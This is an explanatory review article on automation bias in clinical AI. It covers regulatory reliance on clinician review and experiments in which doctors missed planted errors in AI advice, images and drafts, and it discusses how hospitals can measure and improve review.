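# Automation bias in clinical AI: why human review is not enough, and how workflow and training can protect clinicians' judgement

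## What clinicians are asked to do when they oversee AI

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It matters in medicine because hospitals, regulators and developers of artificial intelligence (AI) often rely on a clinician to review the AI's output and approve, change or reject it before it affects a patient. This arrangement is called "human in the loop", and in medicine also "clinician in the loop". A clinician who tends to follow the AI's advice is less likely to catch its errors, so the review is a weaker safeguard than these groups assume.

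*Clinician in the loop*, an analysis in The BMJ by David Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026), starts with an ordinary appointment in which an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and finds a nodule that looks like a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. If the endocrinologist accepts the flag, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the endocrinologist overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI then turns out to be right, the patient's cancer diagnosis has been delayed and the endocrinologist may be liable.

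When a doctor wrongly accepts the AI's recommendation, the patient bears most of the harm, whereas overriding it takes up the doctor's time straight away and may have much more serious consequences for the doctor later. So a doctor who is fairly sure that the nodule is harmless still has reasons unrelated to the nodule to order the biopsy.

The argument that Toro-Tobon and colleagues build on this case runs roughly as follows:

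1. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them.
2. The model comes from engineering. Its attraction is that it promises safety while letting hospitals bring in new systems quickly.
3. In a clinic, it gives a second job to people who already work at the limits of their time and attention. They have to oversee systems whose inner workings they cannot see, and fit each output to one patient's clinical, cultural and moral circumstances.
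4. The model therefore works only if clinicians can care for patients and also reliably detect and correct the errors of complex AI systems. Toro-Tobon and colleagues consider this assumption fragile.
5. If it fails, clinician review is no failsafe, and its main effect is to move responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, a claim about what people can do, which experiments can test. The conclusion is only that a hospital cannot plan as though a reviewer will catch nearly all of the AI's mistakes. A reviewer who catches half of them is still worth having.

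The consultancy Hardian Health reaches a similar view from the manufacturers' side in *Clinician in the AI Loop*. It reports that the vast majority of AI medical devices rely on a clinician to verify their outputs, and argues that over the past decade manufacturers have come to use this check as a crutch, shifting risk from their products onto the people who use them.

### What there is to review

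Reviewing AI involves quite different work depending on the tool. Toro-Tobon and colleagues distinguish between diagnostic AI in radiology, predictive risk scores in emergency departments, and generative AI in primary care.

With an image reader, such as the thyroid tool, the clinician can look at the spot in question on the same picture the software analysed. In every case, the clinician can at least form an independent judgement, meaning their own assessment of the patient, which is based on the evidence and can differ from the AI's. Regulators treat these tools as medical devices, so someone outside the hospital has usually examined them too.

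A risk score is harder to check. It might put an emergency patient's chance of deteriorating overnight at 12%. The clinician can't tell from the screen whether 12% is correct, because the event hasn't happened yet, and even if the patient does deteriorate, that doesn't prove the score wrong. The clinician can ask whether the inputs are accurate and up to date, whether the patient resembles the people whose records were used to develop the score, and whether something at the bedside that the software never received changes the patient's risk. Hospitals often develop these scores themselves, and the scores often fall outside regulation.

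Generative AI in primary care mostly means assistants that run on a large language model (LLM), the kind of text-producing AI behind ChatGPT. These assistants might summarise a patient's record, draft a letter or suggest diagnoses. Many are general-purpose products that no medical regulator has assessed. To review a summary properly, the clinician has to check each statement against the record, then read the record for anything important that the summary left out. This repeats most of the work the assistant was supposed to save, so it is very tempting to skim.

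### Automation bias and its two errors

An error of commission is acting on wrong advice from the software. In the thyroid example, the endocrinologist would biopsy a harmless cyst because the software flagged it. An error of omission is missing a problem because the software did not flag it, as when the software leaves a cancerous nodule unmarked and the endocrinologist misses it too. Omissions are easier to overlook when designing a review step, because a rule that clinicians must confirm every alert does not cover problems that trigger no alert.

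Complacency, a related idea, means watching a system less closely because it has usually been right. A complacent reader glances at the scan or doesn't open it. Automation bias also includes cases where a clinician studies the scan carefully, sees the features of a benign cyst, and still gives the software's opinion too much weight. A reminder to pay attention might help the complacent reader but do little for a clinician who is already looking carefully.

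Clinicians can also fail in the opposite direction, by rejecting advice that was correct. Two measures keep these failures apart. The catch rate is the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer detects and corrects. The wrong-override rate is the share of correct AI outputs that the reviewer changes to something wrong. If the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, the catch rate is *c* and the wrong-override rate is *w*, the share of cases still wrong after review is

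*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI errs in 10 cases out of 100, and the reviewer catches half of those errors but changes 5% of the correct outputs to wrong ones. Five of the AI's errors get through and the reviewer adds 4.5 new ones, for a total of 9.5, barely fewer than the original 10. If the reviewer spoils only 1% of the correct outputs, the total drops to 5.9. Because correct outputs usually far outnumber wrong ones, small changes in the rate at which reviewers spoil them matter a lot. A hospital that trains its staff only to be suspicious could end up with more errors than it started with.

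A hospital cannot calculate either rate from its routine records unless someone has established which outputs were wrong. It can instead place known mistakes, called seeded errors, in test cases to see whether reviewers find them. Researchers often do something similar with vignettes, which are written patient cases.

The concept of automation bias came out of aviation. The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named it in the 1990s, when they studied how people, including pilots, used automated decision aids. In 2012 Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt published a systematic review that brought the idea to clinical decision support, the software that advises clinicians about particular patients. They examined how often the bias occurs, what makes it worse and what reduces it. In current US policy, the Food and Drug Administration cites a 2004 aeronautics conference paper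 by M.L. Cummings for the claim that automation bias grows when a decision is urgent. It is unclear how well findings from aviation apply to clinics. Unlike a pilot watching one aircraft for rare malfunctions, a clinician sees a long series of patients who differ from each other, and may not learn for months whether the machine was right.

### What the rules require

The main European rule is Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, most of the work falls to the provider, the company that supplies the system. It must design a high-risk AI system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. It must also hand the system over in a state that enables the people assigned to oversight to do several things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

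- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it

The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the deployer, here the hospital, to carry out. Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. It requires this only for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance from their physical features), where two competent people must confirm a result before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Its clause on automation bias requires only that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency, and it's an open question how much awareness changes what a busy person does. Article 26 also requires the hospital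 to give the oversight role to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emergency patient triage, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until someone significantly changes their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption also covers new copies of an old model, so a hospital could buy an image reader in 2029 to which Article 14 does not apply.

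The same regulation softened the Act's training duty. Providers and deployers must now take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

Article 14 may never apply directly to medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving the EU's medical device laws to a different part of the AI Act's annex. The Act would then apply to AI-enabled devices only to a limited extent, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. Article 14 is not among the few provisions that apply to products in that part of the annex, though legislators expect the sector's own laws to adopt corresponding requirements in time. The European Parliament's health committee has largely kept the Commission's wider proposal, according to RAPS in *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and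 IVDR revisions*. The full Parliament was due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considers clinician review when deciding which decision-support software counts as a medical device. Its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), is dated 29 January 2026 and is not binding. Software is exempt from the device rules if it meets four statutory criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals from the body. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results. It must support the professional's decision without replacing or directing it. Its purpose must include letting the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software.

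The thyroid tool analyses an image, so it remains a device however carefully a doctor checks it. For other tools, whether the FDA applies the device rules depends largely on how much time the clinician has to review the output. The agency does not intend to enforce those rules against software that estimates a patient's future cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, it is a device that the FDA will oversee. The agency makes this distinction because of automation bias. People in urgent situations do not have enough time to consider other information, so the FDA does not count their review as independent.

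That reasoning applies more widely than the rule does. A tool meant for unhurried decisions can be used in a busy clinic, where its reviewer may have little more time than one in an emergency. The FDA recommends that developers describe the method, data and validation results in plain language, and that the output identify missing inputs. But the criterion concerns what the software is meant to make possible. The FDA leaves it to hospitals to see that clinicians actually carry out the review, though it says some developers may need to run usability tests.

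In January 2024, the World Health Organization (WHO) issued guidance on large multi-modal models, AI that handles images and other data as well as text. *WHO releases AI ethics and governance guidance for large multi-modal models*, an article in the trade magazine MLO, reports WHO's warning that these models can encourage automation bias in professionals and patients, who may overlook errors they would otherwise have spotted or improperly leave difficult choices to the model. WHO also called for governments, companies, healthcare providers and patients to take part in oversight and regulation.

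The first step of the BMJ argument is therefore somewhat overstated. Official bodies do rely on clinicians, but the European and American texts mostly require that review be possible. Neither sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch, or any other numerical target. A hospital can comply with both and still not know whether its reviewers catch any errors.

### Nominal and effective oversight

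Oversight is effective when the person reviewing the AI's output can change the outcome and does so when the AI is wrong. It is nominal when that person only signs off the output. An audit of signatures cannot show the difference. In a Lancet viewpoint excerpted in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues argue that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce review to cursory approval, which makes it "symbolic rather than substantive".

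Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen have proposed four conditions for effective oversight, which Duke Health summarises in *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop*. The clinician has to know the system, have enough time to check its output, be allowed to disagree with it, and be able in practice to step in. In the thyroid appointment, the endocrinologist would need to know how often the tool flags benign cysts and have a few minutes to go back over the images before the next patient. Hospital policy would need to let one doctor overrule the flag without a second signature, and the doctor would need to be able to stop the process before the software sends the flag to the referral system.

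The example also suggests that the four conditions leave out motive. An endocrinologist could meet all four and still order the biopsy, because agreeing with the AI is quick and disagreeing brings paperwork and legal risk. If a hospital wants clinicians to override wrong outputs, it has to make overriding about as easy as accepting.

Individual clinicians cannot solve some of these problems alone. The legal scholar Nicholson Price, whose proposals appear in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), warns that rushed care leaves little room for careful oversight, especially where money is short. For now, Price wants regulators and hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited oversight roles, backed by onboarding, training and continued monitoring. In the longer run, Price would like regulators to evaluate AI systems as tools that can work without constant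 clinician oversight. That would put the burden of proof back on developers, where Toro-Tobon and colleagues think it belongs, but it only suits tools safe enough to run alone.

When a clinician does stay in the loop, the two broad ways to make the review more effective are workflow redesign and upskilling. Workflow redesign changes the work itself, including which cases reach a clinician, what the screen shows and the order in which things happen. One form of it is cognitive forcing, which makes people think for themselves, for example by having them record their own answer before they see the AI's. Upskilling means training staff to use AI well while keeping their own clinical judgement. Training can improve clinicians' knowledge of the tool, but it does not give them more time in the appointment, so it is unlikely to be enough by itself. It also has to contend with the AI taking over some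 of the practice that clinical judgement depends on. Over time, experienced staff may lose skills (deskilling) and trainees may fail to acquire them (never-skilling).

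## What experiments show when the AI is wrong

Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors would catch errors planted in an AI's advice in a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. They posted the results that year as a preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, and published them in NEJM AI in April 2026. The conditions were similar to those in a hospital that trains its doctors in AI, gives them a chatbot and leaves the rest to their judgement.

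All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course on what LLMs can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They then had 75 minutes each to work through six vignettes. They could use conventional reference sources and, if they wished, diagnostic recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three of the six vignettes.

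The scoring covered reasoning as well as the final answer. Under the preregistered plan, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), each physician named three possible diagnoses for each case, listed the findings for and against them, chose a top diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Three physicians marked the answers without knowing which group each answer came from.

The group with unaltered recommendations averaged 84.9%, and the group with planted errors averaged 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). On the top diagnosis alone, the groups scored 90.5% and 76.1%, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

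These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it. Only three of the affected group's six vignettes contained a planted error. If the average covers all six and the errors lowered scores only on those three, the loss on each was about 28 points. Reading the recommendations was also optional. About 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to the research digest NEJM Clinician, so some physicians in the affected group may never have seen the errors.

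The trial can't show what effect the course had on automation bias, because both groups had taken it. Sánchez (2026) makes the same point in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The physician Sam Ashoo (2026), however, writes in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* that AI literacy training made no difference to automation bias in the trial. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. To find out, the researchers would have needed two more groups, both untrained, one with sound recommendations and one with flawed ones. The course would have helped if flawed recommendations made trained physicians lose fewer points than untrained ones.

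The trial also had no group working without AI, so the 14 points are the gap between good and bad advice, and part of that gap may be there because the good advice helped. If the same physicians would have averaged 80% on their own, to take an invented figure, the good recommendations added about 5 points and the partly wrong ones took away about 7. A hospital deciding whether to introduce the chatbot needs to know the size of both effects.

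Two other features of the trial limit how far its result applies to a clinic. The physicians had a generous amount of time, about 12 minutes per case with no other patients waiting, but they could not examine patients or ask further questions, which is often how a doctor discovers that a suggested diagnosis doesn't fit.

### Wrong marks and missing marks on images

Research on image readers started earlier and shows more clearly how experience matters. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category beside each image and believed it came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to make the product seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

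| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups performed almost identically when the software's suggestions were correct, so a department that looked only at those cases could not have told which readers could manage without the software. More experienced readers did better when the software was wrong, but even the most experienced got more than half of those cases wrong.

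*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review written for sonographers, reports that the radiologists were about 80% accurate when the advice was correct. People often describe the results as accuracy "falling" from about 80% to 20%, which makes the 80% sound like the radiologists' unaided score. The experiment has the same gap as the Qazi trial, because these figures don't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 mammograms without a suggestion.

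The exact percentages don't transfer to a working clinic either. The suggestions were wrong in 30% of the test cases, which Sánchez notes is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. These differences could bias the result in either direction. Readers who see a wrong suggestion every few cases have good reason to become suspicious, so rare errors might be even harder to catch. But readers may try harder when a real patient could be harmed.

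Some studies do compare wrong advice with no advice. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (weak bulges in an artery) on 20 brain scans, once with AI marks and once without. On the scans where the AI gave a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated the scan "unremarkable" in 19 of 30 readings without AI and in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

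In this experiment, wrong advice was worse than none, at least for beginners. Experience seems to have protected readers completely, whereas in the mammography experiment it protected them only partly. But there were only nine readers in three groups, so the "very experienced" result may rest on three people, and it would be unwise to use it to exempt senior staff from checks. Jabbour and colleagues also found that a systematically biased model lowered clinicians' accuracy from their baseline to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

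False alarms lead to errors of commission. A study of breast screening in the UK's National Health Service examined errors of omission, using cancers the AI had failed to mark. Ten readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts while researchers tracked their eye movements. Of the cancers the AI missed, the readers found a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they worked with the AI. They also looked at those cancers less often and for less time with the AI, as AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports.

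This is probably the most worrying result among the image studies, because readers could find most of these cancers without the AI but found far fewer with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so it does not show that AI makes screening worse overall. AI can help on average while still harming the patients whose cancers it misses. In a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading.

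### Checking text that an AI has written

It is less obvious where to look for an error in a paragraph than in a mark on an image. A study published in npj Digital Medicine in September 2026 used simulated encounters to test whether junior clinicians could spot hallucinations, statements that a language model makes up, in medical information from GPT-4o. Ashoo reports that the clinicians detected 15.8% of the hallucinations and that 13% of the clinicians found none.

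Participants were also no better at detecting errors when the clinical stakes were higher. Hospitals tend to assume the opposite, that a doctor will skim a routine letter but slow down for something dangerous. If that assumption is wrong, hospitals can't rely on staff to focus on the dangerous outputs and have to direct their attention there by other means. The participants were all junior, so the 15.8% is weak evidence about consultants, but it is relevant to the many hospitals where junior staff would do much of the checking.

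Biro and colleagues tested more experienced doctors on answering patients' messages, a task that some of them already do with AI. They gave 20 primary care physicians from 13 sites in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions. The researchers checked whether the physicians corrected these drafts before "sending" them.

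In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the 20 physicians missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average. Each of the four faulty drafts was missed by at least 13 physicians, and only one physician fixed all four. Yet 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% that they were safe to use. A hospital that evaluated this tool with a staff survey would have concluded that it was working well.

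Unlike the image studies with an unaided comparison, this study doesn't show how many errors the physicians would have made writing the replies themselves, and tired doctors also send wrong answers. The result is still useful for judging a review step, because what matters there is how many of the AI's errors reach the patient, whatever the doctor would have done otherwise.

Specialists may struggle to judge LLM reasoning even in their own field. Leon and colleagues had senior cardiac surgeons rate five language models' answers to 15 complex surgical scenarios, then revise their ratings after seeing expert reference answers. The surgeons withdrew approval in 7.57% of ratings and newly granted it in 2.59%. In the five most heavily weighted areas, they withdrew approval in 10.16% of ratings. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* reports that Leon and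 colleagues attribute the imbalance to surgeons accepting plausible but incorrect reasoning. But if most of the initial ratings were favourable, the surgeons had more approvals to withdraw than to add, which could explain part of the imbalance. The revisions also show only the mistakes that surgeons recognised after seeing the right answer, so they can't be used to estimate how often surgeons would catch errors without it.

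The catch rates in these experiments range from about 16% for hallucinations to about 63% for very experienced readers faced with false aneurysm alarms, and a planner shouldn't average them. How strong automation bias is appears to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The errors were also harder to spot in some experiments than in others, and the experiments' designers chose that difficulty.

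### Rejecting advice that was right

Morais, Godbole and colleagues (2026, *Surgical Endoscopy*) showed 19 surgeons 20 still frames from robotic gallbladder surgery, with overlays suggesting where to cut. The overlays were mock-ups that no AI had produced. The surgeons accepted 43 of 71 wrong overlays (60.6%), as STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) reports, so their catch rate was 39.4%. They accepted 76.9% of the correct overlays, so their wrong-override rate was 23.1%. Overall, 65.4% of their decisions were right.

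The surgeons caught 39.4% of the wrong overlays and wrongly overrode 23.1% of the correct ones. They were only 16 percentage points more likely to accept a correct overlay than a wrong one, so they were not very good at telling them apart.

The percentages also imply that there were about 160 correct overlays, of which the surgeons rejected about 37. The surgeons accepted 43 of the 71 wrong overlays, so they made about 80 wrong decisions in all. Accepting every overlay without review would have led to 71 wrong decisions and been right about 69% of the time, slightly more often than the surgeons were.

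This comparison is a bit unfair to the surgeons, because the two mistakes aren't equally harmful. A surgeon who rejects a good incision line can choose another good one, while accepting a bad line may mean cutting the wrong structure. The surgeons also saw a single frame, without video or the feel of the operation. Still, wrong overrides would make up an even larger share of the mistakes if the AI were more accurate. If it erred in 5 overlays out of 100 and surgeons behaved as they did here, they would accept 3 bad overlays and reject about 22 good ones.

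*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) studied pathologists working with a real model that was rarely wrong. The model displayed an incorrect diagnosis in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the incorrect one in 93 of those 120. The pathologists had switched from a right diagnosis to the AI's wrong one in only 12 of the 93. In the other 81, their unaided diagnosis was already wrong, so counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate it.

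These 81 readings show why experiments need an unaided comparison. A model's own mistakes tend to fall on difficult cases, which people also get wrong. Without the comparison, clinicians who agree with a wrong AI may seem to have deferred to it when they might have made the same mistake alone. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by planting errors in easy cases, but those errors don't resemble the ones a real model makes. Whether clinicians deferred or made the same mistake independently hardly matters for the patient, since the error goes uncorrected either way. The pathologists corrected only 26 of the AI's 120 errors, about 22%.

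The pathologists also seem to have left a good deal of correct advice unused. AI assistance turned 477 wrong diagnoses into right ones and 32 right ones into wrong ones, a clear net gain. But 460 final diagnoses were still wrong, and the AI's errors can account for only 94 of them. If the study judged the pathologists and the model by the same standard, the AI was right in the other 366 cases and the pathologist still ended up wrong. That is about 7% of the AI's correct outputs, and because correct outputs were so common, overriding them produced almost four times as many errors as missing the AI's mistakes did.

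Software that works can also help substantially in surgery. In *Artificial intelligence–based anatomical recognition improves surgeon decision-making during robotic gastrectomy*, surgeons chose incision lines for stomach operations with and without an AI that recognises anatomy, and three experts rated the lines from 1 (clearly unsafe) to 5 (ideal). With the AI, the odds of an unsafe line were about a quarter of the odds without it. The gallbladder experiment used mock overlays to test whether surgeons would resist bad advice, so it doesn't show how often a working system would give such advice.

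### Deference to machines, or just wrong information?

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object to the usual interpretation of such experiments. They argue that the effects come from wrong information in general, not from deference to machines. A physician who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter will probably also reason worse about the patient. If they are right, "automation bias" is a misleading name for what the Qazi trial measured.

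The objection doesn't make the review step any safer, because clinicians who miss two thirds of the errors in AI drafts still miss them, whatever the psychological cause. The cause matters more for choosing a remedy. If clinicians give machines special trust, teaching them about the weaknesses of AI should help. If any confident suggestion would mislead them equally, lessons about AI may not address the problem, and it would make more sense to change when and how clinicians receive advice from any source.

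The most direct test is an experiment by Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), *Do as AI say*. It included 138 radiologists and 127 physicians trained in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant saw eight X-rays, each with a short case description and diagnostic advice, rated the quality of the advice and gave a final diagnosis. The advice was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two.

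Human experts had written all of the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Since the wording was the same, any difference between the groups would have to come from the label.

Radiologists did about 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did about 38% better. Labelling the advice as coming from a colleague or from an AI made no statistically significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group, which supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

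Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced it, but they followed it just as much. So clinicians who say they are sceptical of AI won't necessarily resist its errors, just as the favourable survey answers in the patient-message study were no evidence of careful checking.

When the advice was inaccurate, about 42% of the internal and emergency physicians got the diagnosis wrong every time and 17% got it right every time. Among the radiologists, about 28% were always wrong and 28% always right. Gaube and colleagues call the physicians who were always wrong "susceptible". But each physician saw only two cases with inaccurate advice, which is too few to classify individuals reliably, since someone who follows bad advice half the time could easily end up in either group by chance. And because nobody read the X-rays without advice, some of the "susceptible"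 physicians may simply not have known the answer.

Whether the label matters is still unsettled. A non-significant result doesn't prove that there is no difference, and the published estimates are imprecise enough that the odds of a correct diagnosis could differ between the labels by a factor of about two in one direction. Physicians' attitudes to AI may also have changed since 2021. Sánchez suggests that the fluent, assured prose of language models may make people trust them more than the content deserves, but notes that none of the studies in the review tested this directly.

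A deeper problem is that the human in the experiment was an experienced radiologist. Physicians may have deferred to both the radiologist and the AI because they saw them as experts, in which case equal results would mean equal deference. The experiment can compare the effects of advice from an AI and a human expert, but it would need a source with no authority to separate deference from the effect of simply reading something false.

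The physicians also received advice from the AI and the colleague in exactly the same way, which rarely happens at work. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems*, the researchers' summary of the experiment, notes that physicians often look at a case themselves before asking a colleague, and then talk it over. Software often gives its answer first and may offer little chance to discuss it. So even if the label "AI" has no effect by itself, AI tools could still mislead clinicians more than colleagues do, because their advice often comes first.

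Other evidence is mixed. In a July 2026 study in PLOS Digital Health, Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues asked doctors to judge a treatment for a fictitious disease after an AI had wrongly labelled some patients as highly sensitive to it and others as less sensitive. In one experiment, the treatment worked moderately well in both groups, but the doctors judged it highly effective in the patients labelled highly sensitive. In another, patients healed at the same rate with or without the treatment, and the doctors still made the same mistake, according to DHInsights' *Research suggests that doctors trust AI over evidence* (2026).

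The doctors had the contradicting evidence in front of them, so their errors fit the definition of automation bias better than errors by clinicians who may not have known the answer. But Viñas partly explains the result by the "causal illusion", the belief that two unrelated events are causally connected, which can occur without a machine. Lay people had made the same errors in an earlier study. The two experiments, as reported, don't show whether a colleague's wrong classification would have misled the doctors just as much.

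Radiology residents have reported both learning from AI and deferring to it. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents who changed a mammogram's category after seeing the AI's output were split fairly evenly between those who said it had pointed out something they had overlooked, those who trusted it more than their own first judgement, and those whose reason was something else or unclear. When residents changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. This is weak evidence, because people don't always know why they changed their minds, but it suggests that AI may influence clinicians in both ways.

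Goh and colleagues randomised 50 physicians to diagnose complex vignettes using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Physicians who deferred to the model would have scored much closer to 92%, so the trial is evidence against the idea that physicians simply defer to AI. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians wrote poor prompts, stuck with their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, though they did not test these explanations. Together with the Qazi trial, this suggests that physicians have trouble telling good advice from bad, so they sometimes follow wrong suggestions and ignore correct ones.

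A better experiment would randomise physicians into four groups and give them the same cases:

- no advice
- advice from an unnamed source
- the same advice, labelled as an AI's
- the same advice, labelled as a senior colleague's

Most of the advice would be correct, with a few errors planted in cases that physicians can usually solve alone. On those cases, the drop in accuracy from no advice to advice from an unnamed source would show how much harm the wrong information does by itself. Any further drop under the AI label would be deference to the machine, and a comparison with the colleague's label would show whether physicians defer as much to a human expert. Physicians may guess where the unnamed advice came from, so the researchers should ask them. To rule out a moderate difference, the trial would also need many more physicians than Gaube and colleagues had, or many more cases with wrong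 advice for each physician.

Researchers could also keep the advice and the AI label constant and change only the stated track record, telling some physicians that the system is right 95% of the time and others 60%. If the false content alone misleads physicians, the track record should make no difference. If physicians follow the advice more when told the system is 95% accurate, they are weighing the source, which is partly reasonable. They would show bias if they followed the advice when told the system is 60% accurate, on cases where they do better than 60% by themselves.

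Errors of omission may offer the cleanest test of automation bias, because the clinician reads no false statement. Researchers could show three groups of screening readers the same unmarked mammograms, some with cancer. They could tell the first group that nobody has looked at the images yet, the second that an AI has checked them and marked anything suspicious, and the third that a colleague has done so. If the second group finds fewer cancers than the first, a wrong diagnosis on the screen can't be the reason. If the third group does as badly as the second, the problem is reliance on an earlier check, whether by an AI or a colleague.

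## Finding out why a review step fails

Suppose a hospital seeds errors into its AI's outputs and its reviewers catch only a third of them. The reviewers may not have time to check, or they may have stopped expecting errors. They may not know enough to recognise an error, or their own judgement may shift towards the AI's. They may also notice an error but leave it uncorrected because disagreeing is risky for them. The hospital needs to know the cause before it pays for a remedy, because more time won't help a reviewer who can't recognise the error, and a course won't help one who is afraid of a lawsuit.

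To narrow down why reviewers missed errors, a hospital can ask comparable colleagues to judge the same cases without the AI's output or time pressure. If the colleagues also get them wrong, the cases are too hard or the staff lack the skill. That was probably the main problem in the lung pathology study, where pathologists who agreed with a wrong AI output had usually been wrong without it too. If the colleagues get the cases right, the problem is in the review itself.

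### The cost of checking

Ashoo divides checking an LLM's answer into three steps. Suppose the LLM recommends a reduced dose of a blood thinner for a patient with failing kidneys, and cites a trial and a guideline.

1. The clinician checks that both sources exist and contain what the assistant attributes to them. This is fairly quick.
2. The clinician checks that the assistant has interpreted them correctly. The trial may have excluded patients whose kidneys work as poorly as this patient's. This takes much longer, and the clinician has to understand the research.
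3. The clinician checks that the conclusion follows from all the evidence and suits this patient, who may also be taking a drug that interacts with the blood thinner.

An answer can pass the first two checks and fail the third. Doing all three properly can take as long as answering the question without the assistant. The assistant's explanation of its reasoning is not a reliable shortcut, because the model also generates the explanation, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

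A full check saves time only if the AI is wrong often enough. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time AI saves, describes a test scenario in which fully checking a draft takes 27 minutes. When 5% of drafts are wrong, skipping the check loses an average of 30 minutes per draft, which implies a loss of about 10 hours for each undetected error. If only 1% of drafts were wrong, the average loss would be 6 minutes, less than the time needed for the check. A reviewer who counted only time would therefore stop checking once errors became rare enough.

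The reviewer in that test was a language model checking financial briefs, so its behaviour is not evidence about people. It caught 32% of the seeded errors when it could look up one line of the source document, 48% with three lines and all of them with nine. If people show a similar pattern, one well-chosen look at the patient's record would be much better than none, but catching nearly all errors would take a full check.

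A hospital can look for signs of rushed review in its timestamps. If a full check takes ten minutes and reviewers typically approve an answer after forty seconds, they aren't doing full checks. To test whether lack of time is the cause, the hospital can give some reviewers protected time and see whether they catch more errors. Timestamps alone can mislead, because a longer review isn't always a more careful one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people overseeing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks in several steps), participants who detected a defect tended to spend longer on the task, but some of that extra time may have gone to dealing with the defect.

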